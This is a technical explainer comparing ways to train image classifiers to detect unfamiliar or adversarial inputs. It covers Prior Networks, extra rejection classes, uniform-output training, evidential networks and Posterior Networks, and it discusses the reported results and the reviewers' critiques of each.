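### Classification accuracy

A Prior Network is of little use as a detector if it stops classifying well. In 2018, forward KL's fault barely showed in the error rates. Malinin and Gales had added ordinary cross-entropy to the loss on CIFAR-10, and their Prior Network misclassified 8.5% of test images, compared with 8.0% for a plain network. In 2019 they removed the cross-entropy term and compared forward and reverse KL directly. They trained five networks of each type from different starting weights and combined the five plain networks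 into an ensemble.

| Test error (%) | Classes | Plain network | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Ensemble of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVHN | 10 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8.0 | 14.7 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 30.4 | – | 28.1 | 26.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 41.7 | – | 40.3 | 36.9 |

Forward KL nearly doubled the error on CIFAR-10. Malinin and Gales gave no forward-KL results for the two datasets with more classes, where they considered such networks difficult to train. Reverse KL was at least as accurate as the plain network on every dataset. The 7.2-point gap between the two losses on CIFAR-10 is far larger than the variation between training runs (two standard deviations were at most 0.4 points). However, the reverse-KL networks for SVHN and CIFAR-10 also had a learning rate 100 times lower, so the loss was not the only difference.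 The MNIST and TinyImageNet networks were trained without any outlier data, so their rows do not show how much the outlier part of the loss lowers accuracy.

The evidence for an improvement over the plain network is weaker. A conference reviewer of Malinin and Gales found the analysis of the two divergences compelling but the networks weak for 2019, since their 8.0% error on CIFAR-10 was twice what a wide residual network, a stronger architecture, achieved without special tricks. The reviewer also objected that the paper compared reverse KL only with its own re-implementations of other methods, not with published scores, and still thought the evaluation insufficient after reading the reply. The table therefore supports replacing forward KL with reverse KL, but it doesn't establish that a Prior Network would match or beat a strong classifier.

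### A second problem with many classes

Malinin and Gales still considered forward KL a sensible choice when the correct Dirichlet for every image is known, or when samples from it are available. Distilling an ensemble, which trains a single Prior Network to reproduce the spread of the ensemble's predictions, comes close to that situation because each training image comes with several lists of class probabilities instead of one label.

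Forward KL also failed when Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, tried to distil ensembles for photographs in 1,000 classes and for a translation task with 40,000. Neither forward KL nor the closely related likelihood loss began to converge. The researchers traced the failure to the classes with tiny probabilities. Suppose a network starts with a flat Dirichlet over 1,000 classes, and the target has a precision of 100,000 and gives 99.99% to one class. By their formulas, the gradient of forward KL is about 14 times as large for the logit of each of the 999 unlikely classes as for the logit of the likely one. Training therefore concentrates on matching the exact probabilities of classes that hardly matter.

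With reverse KL, the gradient for the likely class is about 1,600 times that for each unlikely one. Ryabinin and colleagues summarised the ensemble's predictions in a single Dirichlet and used it as the target for reverse KL. They added one to all its concentration parameters to make training more stable. The resulting networks classified better than networks trained from scratch on both tasks, and their uncertainty estimates were competitive with those of the ensembles.

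The spreading over conflicting labels is a more likely explanation for the missing CIFAR-100 result. The second fault probably doesn't explain it, because the hand-set targets give every wrong class a concentration of one, whereas the unlikely classes in the distillation example have about 0.01. With 100 classes, β = 100 and a flat starting point, the forward-KL gradient is already about six times as large for the correct class as for each wrong one.

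### The effect of β when there are many classes

Another reviewer of Malinin and Gales asked how sensitive the results were to the choice of β and how they had chosen γ. Part of the answer is that the same β means different things for different numbers of classes, as the next table shows for β = 100 at three problem sizes.

| Known classes | Precision, benign / outlier | Mean probability of the true class, clear image | Mutual information, fully ambiguous image | Mutual information, outlier |
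|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 103 / 3 | 98% | 0.010 | 0.265 |
| 10 | 110 / 10 | 92% | 0.040 | 0.374 |
| 100 | 200 / 100 | 51% | 0.227 | 0.418 |

With 100 classes, the 99 wrong classes each have a concentration of one, for a total of 99, which nearly equals the true class's 101. A network that reached its target exactly would be only 51% confident on the clearest images. This doesn't lower accuracy, because the true class still has by far the highest probability. But the benign precision is only twice the outlier precision, compared with 34 times for three classes. Malinin and Gales used β = 100 for CIFAR-100, so the ratio between their benign and outlier target precisions was much smaller there than on CIFAR-10. A larger β would increase this ratio.

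### The representation-gap loss

Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, argued that Prior Networks still confuse ambiguous benign images with outliers, even after the switch to reverse KL. The loss gives all of β to one class for a clear image but divides it among several for an ambiguous one, which leaves a flatter distribution that is harder to distinguish from the flat outlier target. The table partly supports this, since a fully ambiguous image is still far from an outlier with three classes, but the difference is small with 100.

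Their remedy was to move the outlier target instead of the benign one. If the concentrations for outliers fall below one, the density leaves the middle of the simplex and collects along its edges and corners, where no ambiguous benign image should be. Simply lowering the outlier targets in the reverse-KL loss did not work well, because it gave them too little control over the concentrations that the network produced. They therefore dropped the KL-divergence and wrote separate terms for the mean and the precision:

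$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}} = -\ln p_y - \frac{\lambda_{\text{in}}}{K}\sum_c \sigma(z_c), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{outlier}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_c \ln p_c - \frac{\lambda_{\text{out}}}{K}\sum_c \sigma(z_c)$$

The total is again the benign part plus γ times the outlier part. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on benign images, and on outliers it is lowest when all classes have equal probability. The remaining terms control the precision through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The weight λ_in is positive, which rewards large logits on benign images. The weight λ_out is negative, which rewards very negative logits on outliers and so makes their concentrations tiny.

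The sigmoid drew the most criticism from the NeurIPS reviewers. One plotted it against the precision and concluded that it was a poor approximation. Since a concentration is α = e^z, the sigmoid of its logit equals α/(1 + α). The result is 0.09 for α = 0.1, 0.990 for α = 100 and 0.999 for α = 1,000, so the sigmoid tracks small concentrations well but barely distinguishes large ones. This is enough for making outlier concentrations small, and the upper bound stops the network from reducing its loss without limit by inflating its logits on benign images. The first reviewer raised the score after the authors explained the choice. Another still couldn't see why they had bounded each logit separately instead of bounding the precision, and thought the method was closer to ordinary training for equal probabilities on outliers, plus a penalty on logits, than to a Dirichlet model.

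The new target also changes which uncertainty measure a detector can use. It trains the network to produce outputs like the spiked Dirichlet (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) from the worked example on outliers. The gap in mutual information between these outputs and benign ones is wider than the gap between a flat Dirichlet and benign ones. But their differential entropy lies between the values for a sharp peak at the centre and a sharp peak at a corner, so rejecting inputs with high differential entropy would no longer work.

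Nandy and colleagues reported better OOD detection than earlier Prior Networks across their benchmarks, but it is less clear that the wider gap caused the improvement. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that they had inferred the confusion they wanted to fix from the average loss, and asked them to demonstrate it in a trained reverse-KL network. In Malinin and Gales's overlapping-clusters experiment, by contrast, reverse KL had kept mutual information low for ambiguous points. The two losses also differ in several other ways, including the return of cross-entropy, so it is impossible to tell from a higher score which change was responsible. The reviewer was satisfied with Nandy and colleagues' reply on the main points.

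The reviewers saw no comparable gain in detecting the network's mistakes on benign images, where the new loss was about as good as its competitors and sometimes clearly worse. They also questioned one of the OOD tests because STL-10 shares several categories with CIFAR-10. A network that flags STL-10 images as unfamiliar may be reacting to differences in image style and rejecting objects it should recognise. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer considered the paper borderline but accepted it because the idea was elegant and novel, and asked for a stronger justification of its design choices.

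## How does an extra class for rejected inputs work?

The developer adds one output to the K known classes, labels all outlier training data as class K+1, and trains the network with ordinary cross-entropy. Unlike a Prior Network, this method doesn't need hand-set target distributions or a special loss. At test time, the system rejects an input if the extra class has the highest probability, or if the extra class's probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

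### The loss and its ideal output

The softmax now runs over K+1 logits, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{benign}}\big[-\ln p_y\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\big[-\ln p_{K+1}\big]$$

where γ is again the outlier weight. To find the output that minimises this loss, consider one input x. Let f(x) be the density of benign data at x and g(x) the density of outlier training data, so that each measures how often its source produces inputs like x. If a benign x has label c with probability P_c, its contribution to the loss is

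$$-f(x)\sum_{c=1}^{K} P_c \ln p_c \;-\; \gamma\, g(x) \ln p_{K+1}$$

This is a cross-entropy with the weights f(x)P₁ to f(x)P_K and γg(x). It is lowest when the predicted probabilities are proportional to the weights:

$$p_{K+1} = \frac{\gamma\, g(x)}{f(x) + \gamma\, g(x)}, \qquad p_c = \frac{f(x)}{f(x) + \gamma\, g(x)}\, P_c$$

The ideal probability of the extra class is therefore the outliers' weighted share of the total density at x. For example, benign data might be three times as dense as outliers at a certain picture, with benign pictures like it being cats 90% of the time and dogs 10% of the time. If γ is 1, the extra class should get 25%, "cat" 67.5%, "dog" 7.5% and "ship" nothing. If γ is 10, the extra class should get 10/13, or 77%, and the system would reject the same picture. Training on twice as many outliers, with the same benign data, has the same effect as doubling γ.

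### Inputs without nearby training examples

The formula depends only on the ratio of the two densities. If f(x) is 10⁻¹² and g(x) is 10⁻¹⁵, the extra class should get 0.1%, even though neither source would produce such an input in practice. If both densities are zero, the formula gives 0/0. No training example constrains the network there, so its output depends on how it extrapolates. Hein and colleagues' theorem about ReLU networks also applies to K+1 logits, and the most probable class far from the data need not be the extra one.

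For this reason, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues consider it reasonable in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) to choose outlier data that cover the whole input space. Uniform noise does this in theory. With noise as the outliers, g(x) is constant, and the extra class's ideal probability depends only on the density of the benign data. But a network can learn to tell photographs from noise without learning anything useful about photographs of other objects, and detectors trained with noise performed poorly in their experiments.

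Adversarial inputs cause a similar problem. The altered panda is close to a benign photograph in pixel values, but its noise pattern almost never occurs in benign data or in ordinary outlier collections. The loss does little to constrain the model's output on such an image unless the outlier training data include something like it. The early designs differ mainly in which outliers they train on.

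### A class for adversarial inputs

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, filled the extra class with adversarial inputs. They trained an ordinary classifier, attacked its training data, and trained a new network on a mixture of two-thirds benign and one-third adversarial inputs. They then attacked the new network on test data. They used two attacks, FGSM and the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA). JSMA repeatedly changes the feature that most helps the attack, so it alters few pixels but may alter them a lot.

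On MNIST, the network assigned to the outlier class 99.9% of FGSM images at about the strength used in training, and 84% of JSMA images with up to 80 of their 784 pixels changed. It misclassified nearly all the other JSMA images. Accuracy on benign digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. The FGSM result is less impressive than it looks, because FGSM is designed only to make the correct label less likely, and moving an image into the outlier class does that just as well as turning it into another digit.

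The results were mixed on two datasets that contain no images. DREBIN describes Android apps by binary features, and the task is to recognise malware. JSMA still succeeded after the retraining but had to change 5.8 features on average instead of 2.3. On a small medical dataset with five measurements per patient, a neural network with an outlier class misclassified only 0.7% of the strongest FGSM inputs, while a logistic regression with the same extra class misclassified 87%. Grosse and colleagues attributed the difference to the logistic regression's limited capacity.

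Grosse and colleagues also trained the MNIST network on one attack and tested it on the other. When trained on JSMA images, it caught 97% of FGSM images at a strength of 0.275, but when trained on FGSM images, it caught only 9.6% of JSMA images. So an extra class for adversarial inputs can miss attacks that its developer did not anticipate. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that later work had broken their defence with optimisation-based attacks.

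### A NULL label that depends on the size of the change

*Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (Hosseini, Chen and colleagues, 2017) adds a NULL label and trains the network to give it a higher probability the more an image has been altered. An image with two altered pixels is usually still readable, and natural test images also differ a little from the training data, so Hosseini and colleagues reasoned that a network trained to reject every altered image would do badly on benign ones.

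To set these probabilities, they attacked validation images after a short initial training phase and recorded how many pixels each attack had to alter. If half of the attacks succeed by altering at most 10% of the pixels, an image with 10% of its pixels altered gets a NULL probability of 0.5. The known classes share the remaining probability. On MNIST, the correct digit gets 90% of it and the other nine digits split 10%. A NULL probability of 0.6 therefore leaves 36% for the correct digit and about 0.4% for each of the others. The effect on the loss is equivalent to showing the same image many times and labelling it NULL 60% of the time.

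During the main training phase, the network trains on a benign image half of the time and an attacked version the other half. The attack changes the image to push the network's output towards equal probabilities for the known classes and a NULL probability of zero. Unlike FGSM, it therefore searches for changes that make the label unreliable without triggering a rejection.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the network only against black-box attacks crafted on a substitute network. None of the attacks succeeded on MNIST, where a targeted attack that changed the image by 10% of the maximum had transferred to an ordinary network 66% of the time. On a dataset of 43 kinds of German traffic signs, the success rate was close to zero when the attack altered few pixels, and below 10% when it altered all pixels slightly. Benign accuracy hardly changed, at 99.46% on MNIST and 97.37% on traffic signs,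 against 99.35% and 97.77% for ordinary networks. However, the attacker had only 100 labelled digits or 150 labelled traffic signs to train the substitute, so the test is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against a better-equipped attacker.

### A dustbin class without adversarial inputs

Generating attacks for training takes time, and new attacks keep appearing. Abbasi and Gagné (2018), in *Out-distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, tried an extra "dustbin" class that contained only natural images from other datasets. For MNIST it held printed letters from NotMNIST, and for CIFAR-10 it held CIFAR-100 photographs, without the categories that resemble CIFAR-10's. Although the networks saw no adversarial images in training, the share of transferred FGSM images that they neither rejected nor classified correctly fell from 65% to 16% on MNIST and from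 48% to 25% on CIFAR-10.

Even with the letters, the MNIST network still made errors on 84% of images altered by DeepFool, an attack that moves an image just across the nearest boundary between two classes. In *Towards Dependable Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs) with Out-distribution Learning*, Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2018) therefore added interpolated images. They averaged a training image with its nearest neighbour from another class, measuring distance by the network's internal features instead of by pixels. The result contains features of both classes, as they believed an adversarial image does. Adding these images cut the DeepFool error on MNIST to 5%.

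Averaged over five black-box attacks, the network with both kinds of outliers rejected or correctly classified over 95% of adversarial images on MNIST and over 75% on CIFAR-10. These figures combine two outcomes that matter differently for a detector:

| Average over five attacks (%) | Correctly classified | Rejected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary network | 19 | – | 81 |
| MNIST, dustbin class | 3 | 93 | 4 |
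| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 44 | – | 56 |
| CIFAR-10, dustbin class | 34 | 41 | 25 |

On CIFAR-10, the dustbin class rejected only 41% of the adversarial images, and the ordinary network already classified 44% of them correctly. The attacker generated the images on a separate network and did not know about the defence.

*Controlling Over-Generalization and Its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues, 2018), a fuller paper from the same group, compares four ways of choosing training examples for the dustbin class. The next table gives the percentage of each kind of input that the CIFAR-10 network rejected. The adversarial training images were generated with iterative FGSM. "C&W" is an optimisation-based attack by Carlini and Wagner.

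| Test input | Adversarial images | Interpolated images | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 and interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.1 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| FGSM | 100.0 | 6.9 | 36.8 | 45.1 |
| Iterative FGSM | 100.0 | 5.1 | 12.9 | 24.8 |
| DeepFool | 14.1 | 5.2 | 33.2 | 40.3 |
| C&W | 1.5 | 8.0 | 18.5 | 39.5 |

The extra class filled with adversarial images rejected every image from the FGSM family of attacks, but only 1.5% of C&W images and almost no CIFAR-100 photographs. This matches the ideal output for outliers that occupy a small part of the input space. Filling the class with natural images rejected a wider range of inputs, but a much smaller share of the images from any one attack. The combination rejected 39.5% of C&W images, more than the sum of the separate rates, 8.0% and 18.5%.

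The combination also rejected 8.7% of benign images. Accuracy on benign images fell from 90.5% to 86.7%, but the share given wrong labels also fell, from 9.5% to 4.6%. Many of the rejections must therefore have replaced wrong labels. Even so, the system would have to pass about one benign image in eleven to a human or another fallback.

### Uniform outputs instead of an extra class

A developer can also keep K outputs and train towards equal probabilities on outliers, as Hein and colleagues did with noise images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, proposed a "confidence loss" for this purpose. Apart from a constant, it is

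$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{benign}}\big[-\ln p_y\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\ln p_c\Big]$$

At test time, the score is the maximum softmax probability. Outlier Exposure, a widely used method by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, is based on the same loss and takes its outliers from a large and varied collection of natural images.

Lee and colleagues showed with a two-dimensional example why the choice of outliers matters here too. They trained a small network on two clusters of points and 100 outliers. When the outliers were spread over a square from −50 to 50 in each direction, the network remained overconfident in areas around the clusters. When they came from a smaller square, from −20 to 20, the network was confident only at the clusters and output equal probabilities in the rest of the large square.

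They then trained a generator to produce outlier images near the edge of the benign data. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with these outliers rejected 39% of scene photographs from the LSUN collection at the threshold that accepted 95% of benign images. An ordinary network rejected 14%, and a network trained with SVHN house numbers as outliers rejected 10.5%.

### What the two losses have in common

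Uniform-output training looks quite different from an extra class, but Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that its ideal output contains much of the same information:

$$p_c = \frac{f(x)}{f(x) + \gamma\, g(x)}\, P_c + \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\gamma\, g(x)}{f(x) + \gamma\, g(x)}$$

The first term is the probability that a network with an extra class would give to class c. The second is the extra class's probability, divided equally among the known classes. In the earlier example with γ = 1, the extra class had 25%, so each of the three known classes gains 8.3 percentage points. The output becomes 75.8% cat, 15.8% dog and 8.3% ship.

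The proof also lets us compare scores for detecting OOD inputs. A network with an extra class offers at least two. One is 1 − p_{K+1}, the estimated probability that the input is benign. This is the best possible score if the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that, with ideal training, a separate network trained only to distinguish benign inputs from outliers would rank inputs in the same order. The other score is the highest probability among the known classes. It is high only if the input looks benign and clearly belongs to one class, so it depends less on the particular outliers used in training. The confidence of a uniform-output network combines the same two quantities in a slightly different way.

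Dividing the extra class's probability among the known classes can destroy information. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises which country issued a one-euro coin. One side differs by country and the other is the same everywhere. Suppose there are 20 countries and the outlier training data are photographs of poker chips. Given a photograph of the common side, the classifier should assign each country 5%, since any of them could have issued the coin. Uniform-output training teaches it to assign each country 5% for a poker chip too, so its output can't distinguish the chip from the coin. With an extra class, the classifier still assigns each country 5% for the coin, but it assigns close to 100% to the extra class for the chip.

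This is the distinction between data uncertainty and distributional uncertainty that motivated Prior Networks. In fact, a Prior Network trained with reverse KL has an ideal output that is equivalent to that of an extra class. The reverse loss averages the target concentrations, so the ideal concentration for class c is

$$\alpha_c = 1 + \beta\, p_c$$

where p_c is the ideal probability of class c in the network with K+1 classes, given the same data and the same γ. For the example picture and β = 100, the concentrations are (68.5, 8.5, 1). Subtracting 1 and dividing by 100 gives back 67.5%, 7.5% and 0%, and the missing 25% belongs to the extra class. A low precision and a high extra-class probability therefore carry the same message. Any difference in performance between these two methods must come from imperfect training, from the choice of score, or from differences in the outlier data.

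The equivalences hold only for ideal outputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that a real network may approach its ideal output extremely slowly, and that each method may have its own tendencies along the way. Only experiments can show whether an extra class works better in practice.

### K classes or K+1?

Lee and colleagues compared the two losses directly and concluded that an extra class can overfit its outliers. Both networks had SVHN as their outlier training data. (The paper's text names SVHN as the benign data, but the labels and accuracies in the results match CIFAR-10.)

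| AUROC | Ordinary network | Uniform outputs | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, used in training | 46.6 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| TinyImageNet, not used in training | 39.6 | 31.8 | 5.2 |
| LSUN, not used in training | 40.7 | 34.8 | 5.6 |

An AUROC of 5.2 means that the extra class was usually less probable for an unfamiliar photograph than for a benign one. It had apparently learned to recognise little besides house numbers. But uniform outputs also did worse than the ordinary network on unfamiliar photographs, so the experiment mainly shows that SVHN is a poor source of outliers for CIFAR-10. The networks were also weak. The ordinary one had an AUROC of 46.6 on SVHN, compared with 90.1 for Malinin and Gales's ordinary network.

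Lee and colleagues also scored the two networks differently, using 1 − p_{K+1} for the extra-class network and confidence for the uniform-output network, so part of the gap may come from the score rather than the training. Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained networks with SVHN as the outlier data and found that 1 − p_{K+1} worked better when combined with the classifier's confidence.

Other researchers favoured the extra class. Hebbalaguppe, Ghosal and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions*, made synthetic outliers by pasting a rectangle from one training image into an image of another class and then applying a corruption such as blur, fog or noise. They reported that K+1 classes led to fewer false positives and false negatives than K, and that benign and OOD images formed more clearly separated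 groups inside the network. However, their illustration of this separation is not a fair test, because the network with K+1 classes had trained on SVHN, the OOD data shown, while the network with K classes had used SVHN only to adjust the confidence of its outputs.

Their benchmark results have a similar problem. With CIFAR-100 as benign data and the threshold set to accept 95% of benign images, their method rejected 97.6% of OOD images, compared with 47.4% for Outlier Exposure. But the two methods used different outliers as well as different losses, and the outliers alone can make a large difference. When Hebbalaguppe and colleagues kept the extra class and varied only its synthetic images, the rejection rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 41.9% to 98.4%.

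Hosseini and colleagues also tried uniform outputs against adversarial inputs and found a worse trade-off between accuracy and detection than with their NULL label, though they gave no figures. It is unclear how much of the NULL label's advantage came from the extra output and how much from the graded targets.

Bitterwolf and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison. They used the same architecture, training schedule and outliers for each loss. The outliers were almost nine million varied photographs from OpenImages. The table shows the percentage of OOD images each network accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of benign images, so lower is better.

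| Benign data | OOD data | Ordinary network | Uniform outputs | Extra class, 1 − p_{K+1} | Extra class, highest known class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | average of seven sets | 53.0 | 15.2 | 18.8 | 16.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 47.9 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 60.4 | 54.1 | 72.0 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | average of six sets | 67.6 | 35.0 | 31.1 | 33.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 75.5 | 47.4 | 11.6 | 37.1 |
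| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.6 | 84.6 | 93.9 | 84.5 |

Uniform outputs did slightly better with CIFAR-10 as benign data, and the extra class did slightly better with CIFAR-100. Averaged over five combinations of benign and outlier training data, the networks accepted between 19.3% and 19.6% of OOD images, compared with 60.8% for ordinary networks. Accuracy was also nearly the same. The extra class showed no sign of overfitting more than uniform outputs when the outliers were this varied.

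The score made a larger difference than the loss. With an extra class, 1 − p_{K+1} was much better than an ordinary network's confidence at detecting house numbers, but worse at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The highest known-class probability gave results close to those of uniform outputs in most of the tests, as the theory predicts. The largest gap was with CIFAR-100 as benign data, where it accepted about ten percentage points fewer of the house numbers than uniform outputs did. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend it as the safest choice when nobody knows what the OOD inputs will look like. It separates benign inputs from outliers, and it still reflects the classifier's uncertainty among the known classes when the extra class gets little probability.

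Another variant has a softmax over the K known classes and a separate yes-or-no output for "benign". It performed about as well as the extra class, and its yes-or-no output can learn from unlabeled benign images. When only 10% of the benign training images had labels, this variant detected OOD inputs better than uniform outputs did. Training on both tasks together also improved performance on each. A discriminator that shared its network with the CIFAR-10 classifier accepted 19.6% of OOD images, while a separately trained one accepted 23.5%.

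### Several extra classes

Grosse and colleagues put images from different attacks into one class, and Abbasi and colleagues mixed natural photographs with interpolated images. A developer could instead give each kind of outlier its own class. If kind j has density g_j(x) and weight γ_j, the same derivation gives

$$p_{K+j} = \frac{\gamma_j\, g_j(x)}{f(x) + \sum_i \gamma_i\, g_i(x)}$$

Splitting the outlier class into several indicates which kind of outlier an input resembles. In the ideal case, it doesn't separate benign inputs from outliers any better, because the extra classes' probabilities add up to what a single class for all the outliers would get.

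Using two extra classes instead of one also changes the rejection rule. Suppose an image gets 45% for "cat", 30% for a class of adversarial images and 25% for a class of OOD images. A single extra class would have 55%, and the system would reject the image. With two extra classes, "cat" has the highest probability, so a system that picks the most probable class would accept the image. The detector has to add the probabilities of the extra classes before comparing the total with the probability of each known class.

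For real networks, several extra classes may still be easier to learn than one. The last layer computes each logit as a linear function of the network's internal features, so the region of feature space where any one class has the highest logit is convex: it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If attacked cats and house numbers lie on opposite sides of the benign images, a convex region that contains both will also cover some of the benign images between them. Two extra classes can cover the outliers separately, whereas with a single class the earlier layers must first learn to bring the different kinds of outliers together.

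## Can a network learn Dirichlet uncertainty without outlier examples?

Prior Networks and classifiers with an extra class both need outlier training data, and both can fail on inputs unlike those outliers. Like Prior Networks, evidential networks and Posterior Networks output a Dirichlet distribution, but they train on benign data alone. An evidential network relies on its loss to keep the concentrations low when an input gives little support to any class. A Posterior Network estimates how dense the training data are near an input.

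### Evidential networks

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax with a ReLU, so that the last layer outputs K non-negative numbers, e₁ to e_K. They called these numbers evidence and added one to each to get the concentrations:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k, \qquad u = \frac{K}{\alpha_0}$$

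The quantity u, called the vacuity, is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence for any class accumulates. With ten classes, for example, evidence of 40 for one class and none for the others gives concentrations of (41, 1, …, 1), a precision of 50 and a vacuity of 0.2. The predicted probability of the leading class is 41/50, or 82%.

Vacuity depends only on the precision, so it can in principle separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. With three classes, it is 0.03 for the sharp Dirichlet (34, 34, 34) and 1 for the flat one (1, 1, 1). Spiked Dirichlets such as (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) can't occur because every concentration is at least one.

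The loss represents the label as a list y, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and averages the squared error over the Dirichlet:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \mu \rVert^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (y_k - p_k)^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{\alpha_0+1}$$

The first sum is the error of the mean prediction and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet. If the class with evidence of 40 is correct, the loss is 0.036 + 0.006 = 0.042. With no evidence for any class, the loss is 0.90 + 0.08 = 0.98. Sensoy and colleagues also tried two losses based on cross-entropy, but these produced excessive evidence and made training less stable.

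A second term penalises evidence for wrong classes. A large circle is evidence for the digit 0, but a 6 can contain one too. If such sixes are rare in the training data, a network trained on the squared error alone may minimise it by still assigning them some evidence for 0. To compute this penalty, Sensoy and colleagues set the correct class's concentration to one and took the KL-divergence between the resulting Dirichlet and the flat one. The penalty's weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, so that the network doesn't settle on flat outputs before it learns to classify.

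The network classified 99.3% of MNIST digits correctly, about the same as an ordinary network. On letters from notMNIST, its predictions had higher entropy than those of dropout, a deep ensemble and several Bayesian networks. The same was true when it was trained on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested on images from the other five. Tests with FGSM images also looked favourable, but the attack did not target the uncertainty. The entropy curves cover only unfamiliar inputs, so a network that was uncertain about everything would also do well on them.

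The loss does not cover inputs away from the training data. Low evidence on a Greek letter depends on the letter lacking the patterns that produce evidence for digits. Hein and colleagues' analysis of ReLU networks suggests that evidence will instead be high far from the data. Each logit eventually changes linearly with distance, so if even one rises, its evidence grows without limit and the vacuity falls toward zero.

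### Too little evidence and too much

Evidential networks can also have trouble learning to classify. When a network uses a ReLU to compute evidence, the slope is zero for every negative input. In *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) proved that a training image with no evidence for any class then contributes no gradient, so the network learns nothing from it. With smoother functions, the gradient shrinks towards zero gradually. On CIFAR-100, a standard evidential network reached only about 36% accuracy, nearly 40 percentage points below a softmax network. Pandey and colleagues added a loss term that encourages evidence for the correct class when evidence is low.

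*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identifies the opposite problem. The standard penalty does not apply to evidence for the correct class, and the squared-error term keeps falling as that evidence grows. Training can therefore keep enlarging the network's features and weights, and the network then also assigns a lot of evidence to unfamiliar images with strong features.

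Their solution treats the class probabilities as a hidden variable with a flat Dirichlet prior. Variational inference approximates the variable's distribution with the best member of a convenient family, here the Dirichlets. The resulting loss keeps the expected squared error but penalises the KL-divergence between the whole output, including the evidence for the correct class, and the flat Dirichlet. The prior also explains the added one, since Bayes' rule adds the evidence to the prior's concentrations of (1, …, 1).

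Tang and colleagues also proved that adding one minimises an upper bound on the expected loss on new data. This is a weaker justification than it sounds, because the bound grows with the prior's concentrations and they allowed only values of at least one, so one was certain to minimise it. The bound also applies only to new data from the training distribution, not to OOD inputs.

They also capped the evidence by computing it from the angle between an image's features and a learned prototype for each class, so that larger features alone can't increase it. The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on BloodMNIST, a set of microscope images of eight types of blood cell.

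| Benign data | OOD data | Softmax | Ensemble of 5 | Standard evidential | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 83.8 | 87.3 | 80.4 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 72.7 | 84.3 | 82.6 | 87.6 |
| BloodMNIST | bowel tissue | 45.1 | 44.0 | 31.3 | 72.0 |
| BloodMNIST | kidney cells | 55.5 | 59.7 | 43.0 | 76.3 |
| BloodMNIST | organ scans | 30.4 | 51.3 | 15.3 | 77.5 |

On all three medical tests, the standard evidential network did worse than chance, usually assigning more evidence to an unfamiliar image than to a blood cell. Tang and colleagues attribute this to unusually large features in medical images, which they illustrate with two examples. But the softmax network also fell below chance on two of the tests, so the evidential loss can't be the only cause.

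The variational network also classified CIFAR-10 much more accurately, at 92.3% against 82.0% for the standard evidential network and 82.9% for softmax. These baselines are weak, since Malinin and Gales's ordinary network had reached 92.0%. Some of the improvement in detection may therefore come from better features.

### Posterior Networks

*Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) objects that no collection of outliers can represent everything outside the training distribution, and that a Prior Network can output any precision on inputs absent from its training data. Their method estimates density instead of outputting concentrations directly.

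An encoder network first reduces an image x to a short list of features, z. For each class c, a normalizing flow then estimates the density of that class's training images at z. (A normalizing flow turns a simple distribution into a complicated one through invertible steps, which makes the density easy to compute.) Multiplying the density by the number of training images in the class, N_c, gives a pseudo-count, and adding one gives the concentration:

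$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c\, p(z \mid c)$$

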